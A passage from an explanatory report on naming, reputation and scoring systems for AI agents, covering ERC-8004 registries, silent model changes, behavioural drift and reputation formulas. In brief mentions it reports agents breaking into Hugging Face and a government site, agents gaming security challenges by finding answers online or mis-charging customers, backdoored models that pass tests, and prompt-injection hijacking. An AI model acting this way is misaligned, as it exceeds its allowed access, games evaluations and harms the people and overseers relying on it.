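Afterwards the buyer agent sends a rating to the Reputation Registry. The rating is a number, perhaps 92, with up to two labels, such as "accuracy" and "invoices". The buyer agent can also link to a longer report that includes proof of payment, and add a digital fingerprint that reveals any later changes to the report. Before recording the rating, the registry checks that it does not come from the account that owns Abacus or one authorised to manage it. The registry does not check that the firm ever hired Abacus, so fake reviews can easily get through.

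The firm can withdraw its rating later, but it stays visible. Anyone can attach a reply, so the operator could post evidence of a refund. The registry leaves scoring to whoever reads the ratings and does not publish an official score.

Ethereum published an earlier version of the standard in which a client could rate an agent, on a fixed scale from 0 to 100, only if the agent had first signed a permission. This would have stopped some strangers from rating the agent, but it would also have let an operator avoid bad reviews by never signing. The current version lets anyone leave a rating.

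A rating may mean little. In June 2026, someone gave an agent on Base called godetia-scout a score of 89 for "accuracy", with the label "contract-scanner". The full entry, which Quicknode displays, says that the reviewer looked over the agent's stated role, registration and other published details, and confirmed that it responded. The description does not mention any contract that the agent had scanned.

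The Validation Registry is meant for work that needs closer checking. Abacus's operator could name a validator and give it the invoices and the results, and the validator would return a score from 0 to 100. The validator might put down a deposit, called a stake, and run the job again, losing the deposit if its report is dishonest. It might instead check evidence from special hardware about which code ran, or a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output.

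Validation would help most with credence goods. But the operator requests it, so it could submit only the jobs that went well. Singh reports that the developers have withdrawn the Validation Registry from the official networks for more work, and that teams who need validation arrange it through other providers.

The table compares ERC-8004 with the other designs.

| Design | Who issues the name? | What proves control? | Who answers for the agent? | Who can revoke the name? |
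|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload identifier (Kasselman and colleagues) | The organisation running the agent | Credentials from that organisation | That organisation | That organisation |
| Agent passport (Sharif) | An issuing authority | The agent's secret key | Depends on the issuer's checks | The issuing authority |
| Agent Name Service | Built on the domain name system | Control of the domain | The operator on record | Registrars can suspend the domain |
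| Know Your Agent | A payment or identity company | A signed token | The person or company it has verified | The company that issued the token |
| ERC-8004 | A program open to anyone | The owner's secret key | Nobody, unless the owner volunteers | No outside authority |

ERC-8004 handles uniqueness and control well, but it is much less useful to a client who wants compensation, because the owner on record is just an account number. The standard is deliberately designed without an outside authority because the identifier is meant to be "censorship-resistant", so nobody can take a name away from a thief or a fraud.

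Owners can also sell their tokens, and the feedback passes to the buyer. Singh advises clients to check whether an agent has changed owners before trusting its history. Sharif's passports cannot be transferred, which avoids this problem, although someone could still buy the company that holds one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends tying an agent's identity to its operator, software version, permitted tasks and payment authority as well as its past behaviour. ERC-8004 leaves owners to describe most of this themselves.

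### Who has registered?

ERC-8004 is less widely used than its number of registrations suggests. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 173,473 registrations made on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They checked whether each agent had a correctly formatted registration file that declared at least one service.

| Blockchain | Registrations | No file location | Valid file and a declared service |
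|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% |

That is roughly 12,000 agents, or about 7% of the total. The number doing useful work could be lower, since a declared service may have no customers. It could also be somewhat higher, because the researchers rejected any file whose format label did not match the standard exactly, and some of those agents may still work.

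Most of the empty registrations will probably stay empty. Among agents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain that registered without a file and added one later, more than 90% did so within a day. Many registrations also came in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total. The 1% of accounts with the most agents owned 58.5% of all agents on that blockchain.

Bulk registration can have an innocent explanation. An account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agent tokens on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate accounts. But Xiong and colleagues also found that the 50 most common texts accounted for 77% of the roughly 99,000 usable agent descriptions. On BNB Smart Chain, 91% of the agents with usable descriptions advertised trading services, and most of those used one of two templates.

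A study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, cited in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, also found many registrations and little activity. A listing in the registry is therefore very weak evidence that anyone has ever used the agent. The standard was only a few months old when Xiong and colleagues collected their data, so these figures do not show that open registries must fail.

### Should every name lead to a responsible person?

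Some governments want a more official system. Biometric Update reports that Estonia plans to assign digital identities to AI agents. It also reports, citing the South China Morning Post, that China has announced its first national standard for connecting agents, which includes a unified framework for managing their identities.

Existing public systems could support only part of this. In November 2026 Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank assessed how well they can answer questions that a government office should ask before dealing with an agent. She found them strong at confirming the identity of the person who approves an action, but only partly able to establish whom an agent is acting for. They are weak at proving that someone may represent a company, and they do not yet have a way to confirm that an agent is authorized to take a specific action. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet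 establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, set up a group in July to work on these gaps. The group can write specifications but not binding standards.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* argues that every agent should have a unique identity and a named owner, citing two incidents involving OpenAI agents. In July 2026, agents taking part in an internal OpenAI security test broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later. Another OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on an Australian government site on 18 June, but the agency did not hear about it until 10 September.

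The World Bank similarly wants each agent to have a known provider and clear rules about who is liable, and it advises services to accept only agents they can verify. Verification would not have kept the OpenAI agents out of Hugging Face, because an agent that gets in through a software flaw bypasses the identity check. William Zhang, also of the World Bank, compared agents to teenagers at a party. The host can check who they are at the door but still has to watch what they do inside.

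Tying names to people also makes whitewashing harder. An issuer of names that knows Agate's operator used to run Abacus can refuse the new name or attach the old record to it. ERC-8004 has no issuer to make that connection. Of the arguments for tying names to people, this one is the most relevant to whether users can tell good agents from bad ones.

The objections concern privacy and open entry. Flanagan points out that an agent's dealings can reveal more than a person's web browsing does. An airline might learn from a booking that the traveller has a medical condition and a tight budget, and is going to a job interview that their current employer doesn't know about. The airline needs only some of this. If a person's agents use the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine such details from many sites.

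A public blockchain can make this worse because its records are permanent. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* criticises ERC-8004 for publishing the reviewer's account, the agent's number, the rating and the labels each time a client leaves feedback. Once someone links an account to the invoice firm, the firm's suppliers could see when it started using a service that looks for overcharging.

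Strict identification could also keep out newcomers. An honest developer in a country with poor company records may be unable to prove who is behind an agent. Whoever decides which documents are good enough can favour established companies or exclude political opponents. Supporters of open registries would rather accept some worthless names than give anyone that power.

Distinguishing an agent's operator from its users resolves part of the disagreement. A client harmed by Abacus needs to find its operator, while Flanagan worries about the people who use agents. A scheme could name the company that sells an agent's services without naming the company's customers. Flanagan notes that a service can often confirm that an agent has permission to act without learning who gave that permission. This separation is harder when people run agents for themselves, as many do with OpenClaw, because the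 operator and the user are the same person.

For those cases, an issuer could verify the operator privately, assign a pseudonym and reveal the real name only under a court order. The issuer could also stop the operator from getting more pseudonyms. This hides the operator's identity from other companies and the public, but everyone has to trust the issuer, which is the kind of central party ERC-8004 is designed to avoid. The issuer would also have to keep its files secure, since a leak would expose every operator at once.

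A verified name also does not guarantee compensation. If Abacus's operator is a registered company with two employees and an empty bank account, the invoice firm will know whom to sue but may still recover nothing.

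## Does an agent's past record predict what it will do next?

Once an agent has a lasting name, a client can look up what earlier clients reported about it. Those reports help only if the agent still behaves as it did for those clients. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that nobody can count on this with agents built on language models, and that reputation is therefore the wrong way to govern them. If they are right, better names and more honest reviews would make little difference.

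### The case against giving agents reputations

Hu and colleagues begin with eight conditions that let reputation work among people. People keep one identity, behave fairly consistently and meet the same partners again. They remember what they did, and what others have seen them do helps predict what they will do next. Punishment hurts them, they can't easily become someone else, and they learn from what happens to others who cheat. Having a body secures much of this, because others can recognize a cheat by his face.

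They argue that four features of agents break these conditions. An operator can replace parts of an agent while keeping its name. The agent's persona, the character it presents to users, can change with new instructions or drift during a long conversation. Its memory is detachable, because using a model does not alter its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the operator can wipe any notes the agent keeps. An agent whose notes say it has been punished may produce contrite sentences, but the lesson disappears with the notes. Finally, agents are easy to copy, so an operator who deletes one with a bad reputation can start an identical one in seconds.

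The title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have never settled whether to hold responsible the whole person or each personality. Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case, because a patient at least has a single body.

### Three ways to escape a record

Hu and colleagues describe three forms of what they call laundering. An operator can keep an agent's good name but change the system behind it. An operator can also escape a bad record by taking a new name, though whether this is worthwhile depends on what the new name costs. Or someone can copy a trusted agent, alter the copy and offer it under another name to benefit from the resemblance. The copier may not need the original's files, because researchers have reproduced the behaviour of machine-learning models just by sending them queries.

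A change in an agent is hardest for clients to notice when the agent has a good record. Suppose Abacus has done 500 jobs and earned 500 good reports. An agent that failed one job in a hundred would have less than a 1% chance of such a run, so the invoice firm can reasonably expect Abacus to fail less often than that. Then the operator switches to a cheaper model that fails one job in ten. The name, the price and the 500 reports stay the same. After another 100 jobs, about 98% of all Abacus's reports are still good. The figure doesn't fall to 95% until about 500 jobs after the switch, and by then 50 clients have had a bad result.

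That calculation assumes clients notice every failure. If they notice only three in ten, which is quite possible with missed duplicates, 3% of the new reports will be bad and the overall figure will never fall below 97%.

### When the model changes without notice

The operator may not know about the change. Most operators rent a model from its developer or from a hosting company, and either can change what it supplies. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine developers. DeepSeek used one model name, "deepseek-chat", for ten documented releases over nineteen months. All nine developers offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering them was the one in the developer's published safety tests.

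Hosting companies can also run the same model at lower numerical precision, which saves computing power and may affect its answers. Only one of the seven hosts disclosed the precision it used for each model. These figures measure disclosure, not how often hidden changes affected users.

Choosing a fixed version helps, but perhaps not completely. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model's answers changed even though Anthropic documents the model's identifier as a fixed snapshot. One component of the bias under study halved, while a related one did not change. Customers cannot control the software that serves the model, so the model's behaviour may change even with fixed weights.

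### How far does behaviour shift?

The experiment closest to Abacus's switch is in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). They gave three open-weight models the same persona, memories and rules, and pressured them to break company policy in scenarios from twelve regulated fields. In each scenario the agent chose from a set of actions, and a separate model classified its choice as compliant or not. The study ran 5,760 trials.

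With the full set of instructions and memories, Gemma complied in 97.1% of trials, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. The gap between DeepSeek and GLM was no larger than the variation between repeated runs of one model, but the 3.3 percentage point gap between Gemma and GLM was larger. An operator who replaced Gemma with GLM would more than double the share of violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%. Before each scenario, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle such pressure, and in every trial it promised to comply. A client would therefore learn nothing by asking Abacus whether it is still as careful as before.

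Updating a model can matter as much as changing supplier. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions as essay markers. Severity changed in every pair, but in no consistent direction, so a client could not correct for an update by assuming that newer models are stricter. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) studied 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions. The researchers flagged 19.0% of the GPT-5 conversations as unsafe and 27.8% of the GPT-5.1 conversations. People may have asked the later model different questions, and the researchers conclude only that risk did not fall as ChatGPT was upgraded.

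*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reversal, in a test of how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, the version of ChatGPT-5 that OpenAI supplies to programmers showed about ten times as much bad behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, as good behaviour, such as pushing back. By October, the model supplied under the same name showed roughly the reverse ratio. The comparison covers only fourteen opening prompts, and the August results came from an earlier benchmark. The model's name also ended in "latest", so users should have expected changes.

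Instructions and memory have less predictable effects. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, adding the persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated world in which researchers transplanted either one agent's persona or its memories into another agent. Across twenty pairs, each kind of transplant moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's.

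An agent's behaviour can also drift even when none of its components change. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) interrupted copies of a long programming session to ask the agent unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but answer "Python" after hours of coding. Of 23 models, 17 moved away from their usual manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The drift often appeared early instead of building up steadily, and one short reminder largely reversed it.

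Whether an agent's long history should concern a client depends partly on the task. Agents with a long history made more accurate tool calls when they continued the same task, probably because they still had the relevant details. In ordinary chat, they more often ignored instructions about the format of an answer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked the internal activity of three models, found little drift in coding conversations and more in those about therapy and philosophy. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), the share of the assistant's turns that strayed from its intended role rose from 3% at the start to a peak of 38% during physical wellness sessions with older adults, but never exceeded 11% in social sessions.

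A record can be reliable despite this kind of drift. If Abacus always gets careless near the end of a long batch, and its earlier clients also had long batches, their reports already reflect the carelessness. The record becomes misleading when the pattern changes or when a new client's work differs from that of earlier clients.

### Whose reputation survives a change?

Companies have no bodies either, yet their reputations seem to work. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation ultimately depends on people, because shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. But most agents also have people behind them, such as Abacus's two owners, so they meet the same condition.

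A company can also keep its name while its staff change. An accountancy practice may have replaced all its staff over ten years, but clients still have good reason to consider its history, because the partners who chose and supervised the old staff also chose their replacements. Abacus's record is likewise partly evidence of how well its operator selects and tests models. The comparison is limited, since an accountancy practice rarely replaces its whole staff overnight, and its clients would probably notice if it did.

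*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can remain the same agent after a change of model, provided that its stored identity, its memory and the authority to continue carry over. It does not claim that all models perform equally well. After Abacus changes models, its name can therefore still identify who is responsible for it, even if the name is no longer a good guide to how well it reads invoices.

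Hu and colleagues accept that clients can hold the operator to account today but expect this to get harder. As agents hire other agents, the person at the top of the chain may take the blame for actions they could barely influence. Some agents may eventually have no person responsible for them, for instance because another agent created them or their owner abandoned them while they were still running. The threat of lost business could then work only if agents themselves respond to penalties. Some of the experiments described later examine whether they do.

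Still, the invoice firm can insist on an agent with a named operator, just as it might refuse to deal with a supplier that has no address. Hu and colleagues also discuss a proposal for "algorithmic corporations", which AI systems would run but people would own, so that there would always be an owner to hold liable.

They are not reassured by models becoming safer and more stable. They argue that better training may steady an agent's persona, but the operator can still replace the agent's parts and copy it easily, and its good behaviour depends on its particular configuration. This last point is persuasive, but it supports keeping a record of each configuration rather than dismissing records as useless.

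### Prediction without punishment

Much of the case against reputation concerns punishment. Hu and colleagues conclude that none of the four standard reasons for punishing someone (deterrence, retribution, incapacitation and rehabilitation) applies to an agent that cannot suffer or learn from experience. This is a serious problem for using reputation to discipline agents when there is no operator to hold responsible. But reputation can still help users sort reliable agents from unreliable ones, just as breakdown records help people choose a washing machine.

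Fixed weights even make it easier to sort reliable agents from unreliable ones. The model behind Abacus processes the 501st batch with the same weights as the first unless someone replaces it, whereas a human bookkeeper may get bored or start drinking. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found consistent habits in a collection of 345,667 records of agents at work. Using a sample that covered 80 models, they removed the estimated effects of the task and the surrounding software, then looked for habits that stayed stable within a task, carried over to other tasks and differed between models. Of 318 measured features, 79 met these criteria, and the researchers reduced them to six traits, such as how much an agent plans and how much it talks.

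Most of these traits are matters of style, and a talkative agent may be careful or careless. Planning, however, was associated with success at tasks. The researchers also chose the 79 features because they were stable, so they cannot represent everything an agent does. Still, the results are good evidence that agents have some consistent behaviour for a record to capture.

Hu and colleagues distinguish trusting someone's commitments from relying on statistical regularities. They consider such trust impossible with agents but describe such reliance as only "degraded". Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that an agent's score is "systematically misleading". The measurements so far fit "degraded" better, because some changes of model made little difference and others made a large one.

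Their best evidence for the stronger claim is that researchers have trained models to behave well in tests but misbehave when they meet a particular trigger. A record of real jobs is less vulnerable to this than a test score. But 500 routine batches may reveal little about what Abacus would do if it had an unusually valuable chance to cheat, or if hidden instructions in an invoice hijacked it.

They also accept that reputation worked in RepuNet, the simulation in which agents rate and gossip about one another, because the agents kept the same identities and their configurations stayed stable. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone can create these conditions in an open market.

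### What copies can contribute

An agent's record can also be more informative because agents are easy to copy. Suppose a configuration makes a serious mistake in one of every thousand monthly batches. A single firm would need 83 years to send it a thousand batches. If 500 firms used copies with the same configuration and shared their reports, they would reach a thousand in two months, faster than any human bookkeeper could.

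Much of a trusted agent's record also applies to a faithful copy, at least as evidence of how the copy will perform. The laundering that Hu and colleagues describe misleads clients when the copy differs from the original, or when clients assume that its new operator is as conscientious as the old one.

Pooling reports therefore requires knowing what the copies share. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that one configuration may run as thousands of instances at once, but each instance can collect its own memories. Agents that share only a model have less in common. *MedicalHarness* (2026) tested five models on medical tasks with different harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in results, the harness for 12%, particular combinations of the two for another 12%, and chance differences between runs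 for the rest. If these proportions held for invoices, Birch's record would be useful to a firm considering Abacus, which runs on the same model, but the firm would still need Abacus's own record.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about banks in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. They would reuse evidence about shared components across many agents but assess each combination of components separately, because components can fail together in ways they do not fail alone. They also warn that a fault in a shared platform, such as a corrupted tool in its catalogue, could affect every agent built on it at once without appearing in any single agent's assessment.

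Pooling can be abused too. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) examines systems that let good work at one skill raise an agent's standing in another. Such a system needs less data about each skill, but an agent can build a good reputation at an easy skill to gain undeserved trust at a hard one. An operator could probably exploit pooling across similar agents in the same way, by advertising a well-regarded model while skimping on the rest of the agent.

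### Tying the record to the configuration

Hu and colleagues want constraints and monitoring that apply before harm occurs, along with "configuration binding", which links an agent's identity to what is actually running. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the reputation. Their wider programme goes beyond user choice, but configuration binding could also repair the records that users rely on. *SoK* (2026), a review of infrastructure for agent markets, similarly argues that evidence of what an agent can do must be connected to the configuration now serving clients.

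The usual tool is a digest, a digital fingerprint that reveals any change to a file. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), an agent's registered identity includes a commitment to its program and a digest that can cover the model's weights, instructions, tool permissions and safety rules. When the agent starts, it must prove that what it loaded matches the registration. The operator registers later versions as updates, which links them in one history. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular program ran without revealing its contents. This would help an operator whose instructions are a trade secret.

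Abacus's operator could calculate a digest of its own instructions, but not of a model it rents, because it has never held the model's files. It could record only the name the developer gives the model, and the developer might change what that name refers to. Abraham and Bucknall found that one host, Replicate, labels each version with a digest and keeps old versions available, so it is technically possible to identify the exact version of a rented model. The other companies they studied did not offer an equivalent.

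Without such labels, outsiders can look for signs of a switch in the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines ways to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and explains why this is difficult for customers who can't see the weights or the machines. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method for catching a provider that substitutes the model on only some requests. The method measures how typical each answer would be of the advertised model, adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, and raises an alarm if too many answers are still atypical. It detected low rates of substitution with relatively few queries, although many clients would need a specialist to run it.

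A simpler approach is to require disclosure and let old evidence expire. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes that each agent publish its estimated reliability, the test behind the estimate, the version tested and an expiry date. A new version would cancel the earlier evidence and require fresh tests. Mittal gives a theoretical argument but has not tried the design on a working market. An operator who hides a change would also escape the rule until somebody noticed.

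### Which changes should count?

If every change to an agent reset its record, most agents would never build one. An agent that remembers each client's preferences changes a little with every job, so a strict rule that reset the record whenever memory changed would limit it to a single job. Hu and colleagues include memory in their rule but acknowledge that the right level of detail is an open question.

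*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) separates an agent's capabilities from its context. Adding or altering a tool invalidates the agent's certificate, but new memories and preferences do not. This rule is practical and may suit permissions, since a memory does not give Abacus access to the firm's bank account. It is less suitable for predicting behaviour, given how much transplanted memories changed what agents did in the simulated world. In MedicalHarness, the model usually mattered more than the harness, but the harness mattered more for the three main models on memory tasks. This is another reason to be careful about fixed lists of which parts of an agent are important.

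Hsu and colleagues propose that each assessment list the changes that cancel it, those that require partial retesting and those that have no effect. For a bank's agent, the changes that cancel an assessment would normally include a new area of work, a more consequential type of action, the loss of an important safeguard, or a new model that could alter the behaviour already tested. Someone still has to judge whether a new model could alter that behaviour, and the operator has an interest in deciding that it could not.

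Comparing behaviour directly leaves less to the operator's judgement. *RADE* (2026) suggests running the old and new versions on the same requests and measuring how often the outcomes differ. Abacus's operator could keep 1,000 past invoices and count how often the two versions make different choices between passing an invoice, flagging it and referring it to a person. If they differ on 40, the measure is 4%. Someone would then have to check those 40, because the new version may have corrected old mistakes. The measure would also miss cases where both versions flag an invoice but only one gives the right reason.

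Abraham and Bucknall combine the two approaches. Under their proposal, a large change in a model's ability, or in how often it refuses requests, would require a full new evaluation. A smaller measured drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as instructions or tools would require a public notice. They do not claim to know where the thresholds should lie. They also warn that developers could tune their models to the standard test questions while behaviour drifted in areas the questions don't cover, and suggest rotating the questions or keeping some secret.

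Resets also create bad incentives. An operator with 500 good reports might put off a security fix to avoid losing them, while one with 50 bad reports could change a line of instructions to clear his record without giving up his name.

A directory could avoid both problems by keeping the operator's whole history and marking where each configuration began. The invoice firm would then see that Abacus had 500 good reports with its old model and 12 with the new one. The firm could wait for more reports, or plant its ten known errors in the next batch and count how many Abacus finds.

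## How is a track record turned into a score, and how much does the score reveal?

An agent's track record may contain hundreds of results, so a reputation system condenses it into a score that lets the invoice firm compare several agents quickly. Operators can fake reports, but even honest reports can produce a misleading score.

### What an average hides

The simplest score is the share of reports that are good. If Abacus's only report is good, Abacus scores 100%. Birch, with 98 good reports out of 100, scores 98%. A directory that ranks agents by this score puts Abacus first on the basis of one job. The score also gives a report from two years ago the same weight as yesterday's, and a misspelt name the same weight as a payment to a fraudster.

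An average makes sense only if all the ratings measure the same thing. ERC-8004's Reputation Registry has a function that returns the plain average of the ratings a client selects. Xiong and colleagues found that reviewers used scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, as well as yes-or-no values. On Base, more than 700 entries recorded an agent's revenue, averaging about 1,600. An agent with ten ratings of 60 and one revenue entry of 1,600 would have an average of 200, but its median, or middle value, would still be 60. Selecting ratings with the same label doesn't always help, because reviewers on Ethereum used the label "review" for both five-point and hundred-point ratings.

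### The Beta formula

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that takes the number of reports into account:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one, so a newcomer scores 0.5. An agent with 9 good reports and 1 bad one scores 10/12, or 0.83. An agent with 90 good and 10 bad scores 91/102, or 0.89, although 90% of the reports are good in both cases. Abacus's single good report now gives it 0.67, well below Birch's 0.97.

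The formula starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each report then makes some rates more likely and others less. The result is a range of plausible rates called a Beta distribution, and the score is its mean. More reports usually narrow the range. After 9 good reports and 1 bad one, there is a 95% probability that the agent's true success rate lies between about 59% and 98%. After 90 good and 10 bad, the range is about 82% to 95%.

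The score alone does not show this width, so a newcomer looks the same as an agent with 50 good reports and 50 bad ones. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. Cairn avoids this problem by publishing a confidence figure next to each score. The figure is 0 for an agent without reports and 0.5 after three fresh reports at full weight. By default, Cairn does not recommend agents with low confidence.

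A starting score of 0.5 is also too low in a market where most agents do well. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a labour market for AI agents, instead bases the starting score on all agents' recent results at the same kind of task. If they succeeded 95% of the time, a newcomer starts at about 0.95.

Clients can also give more detailed reports than "good" or "bad". Jøsang and Ismail let a client rate one job as partly good and partly bad. They also give more weight to reports on valuable transactions, so an agent can't earn a high score just by doing hundreds of trivial jobs.

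### Letting old reports fade

Because agents change, Jøsang and Ismail also reduce the weight of old reports, multiplying it by a "forgetting factor" below 1 each time a new report arrives. In the previous section's example, Abacus switched to a model that failed one job in ten, but 100 jobs later fewer than 2% of its reports were bad. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, bad reports would make up about 6% of the total weight, which is closer to the new failure rate of 10%.

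Discounting old reports loses evidence. With a factor of 0.99, the total weight of an agent's reports can never exceed that of 100 fresh ones, however many jobs it does. With a factor of 0.9, the limit is 10, so a flawless agent can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiations between language-model agents, reports this ceiling and a floor of 1/12. A score with a factor this low reacts quickly, but it can't distinguish an agent that fails once in a hundred jobs from one that fails once in a thousand.

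Reports can also lose weight as they age. Cairn halves a report's weight every three days, which may suit a web service that agents use constantly. The invoice firm hires its agent once a month, so by the next batch its last report would have less than a thousandth of its original weight. An idle agent's score in Cairn also drifts back towards 0.5. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a reputation system for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. In that system, an idle agent's score stays the same but becomes more uncertain, which is fairer to a good agent that has had little work for a month.

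A directory that records each configuration change can instead give full weight to every report since the latest change and much less to earlier ones.

### Weighting reports by who wrote them

A report from a reliable source should count for more than one from an unreliable source. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) applies this idea to file-sharing networks, where the computers that supply files also rate one another.

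Suppose Abacus, Birch and Cobalt hire one another for parts of their jobs. Each agent takes the number of satisfactory jobs another has done for it and subtracts the number of unsatisfactory ones, counting any negative result as zero. It then divides its trust between the others in proportion to these results.

| Trust given by | To Abacus | To Birch | To Cobalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus | – | 75% | 25% |
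| Birch | 50% | – | 50% |
| Cobalt | 100% | 0% | – |

If all three opinions count equally, Abacus receives half of all the trust, and Birch and Cobalt receive a quarter each. EigenTrust then repeats the calculation, weighting each agent's opinion by the share of trust that agent has just received. Abacus's opinion now counts twice as much as Birch's or Cobalt's, and since Abacus prefers Birch, Birch moves ahead of Cobalt. After more rounds the shares settle at about 42% for Abacus, 32% for Birch and 26% for Cobalt. Shares that another round would leave unchanged form an eigenvector, which gives the method its name.

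In every round, EigenTrust also reserves some trust for a few members chosen in advance, such as the founders of the network. This limits how much trust a group can gain by praising only its own members. But somebody has to choose these members, so the method still needs a small central authority.

The shares are relative, so readers can't tell from Abacus's 42% whether all three agents are excellent or all three are poor. An agent with mostly bad reports gets the same zero as one that nobody has used. Kamvar and colleagues also assume that a member who provides good files will rate others honestly, but a member can provide good files and still rate others dishonestly. Even if they are right, EigenTrust would have no record by which to judge the invoice firm's reports, because the firm doesn't sell a service.

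### How many tasks does it take?

None of these formulas can make up for a lack of evidence. Suppose an agent fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So after *n* tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use this "rule of three" to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

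By this rule, 300 clean tasks rule out only failure rates above 1%. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000 clean ones. Each failure raises the number of tasks needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests control software trained by trial and error. It calculates that showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 45 trials if there are no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

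Comparing two agents takes more evidence still. If their failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of tasks each must do is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For failure rates of 1% and 2%, this gives about 2,300 tasks per agent. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally good agents (5% significance) and an 80% chance of finding this difference if it exists (80% power). *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), which studies how agents recover from mistakes, similarly finds that when the success rates of possible next steps differ by 5 to 10 percentage points, identifying the best one with a statistical guarantee would take hundreds or thousands of runs of each.

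A user who only wants better odds of choosing the more reliable agent needs less data. Suppose the firm compares two agents that have each done 300 jobs, chooses the one with fewer failures and tosses a coin if they tie. If their true failure rates are 1% and 2%, the firm will choose the better agent about 84% of the time. With 30 jobs each, it will do so only about 60% of the time. Small samples are even less useful when there are many agents to choose from. If a directory has 100 agents that all fail 2% of the time, about 55 of them will have perfect records after 30 jobs.

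These calculations assume that the tasks are independent and resemble the user's own, that the agent stays the same, and that clients notice every failure. If clients notice only three failures in ten, 300 clean reports rule out only failure rates above 3.3%. Invoices in one batch are not independent, since a faulty scan can spoil all of them. Safety tests have similar problems. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines near-zero failure rates published by AI developers and warns that repeated attempts at one challenge cannot be treated as independent trials, and that a figure of 0% means little without the number of trials.

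### Where the evidence could come from

Agents could collect this much evidence because they work quickly and their copies can pool reports. If 500 firms each send one batch a month to copies of the same agent, the copies will receive 2,300 batches within five months.

However, the configuration has to stay the same for that long. DeepSeek's ten releases under one name came about two months apart on average. To show within two months that it fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, an agent would have to complete about 5,000 tasks a day without a failure. Copies also share their faults, and a fault that appears only after the new year would not show up in any earlier report.

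If customers don't write reports, much of this evidence will be lost, but software can write them instead. In one setup for Cairn, each time an agent uses a tool, a small language model reads an excerpt of the result and submits a rating. Chard and colleagues also had a model rate about 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.03) with the upvotes the agents had received, so popularity may be a poor measure of quality. A second model's ratings agreed closely with the first's (correlation 0.85), although two models can make the same mistakes.

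*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes updating an agent's score from verified results and giving less weight to unverified claims. At each review, it multiplies together measures of success, speed, cost and audit results, so a fast, cheap agent that does badly in audits still gets a low score. Reviewers also need to see how an agent reached its result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that solved security challenges by finding the answers on blogs, and others that refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount. A record of which tasks an agent completed can hide both problems.

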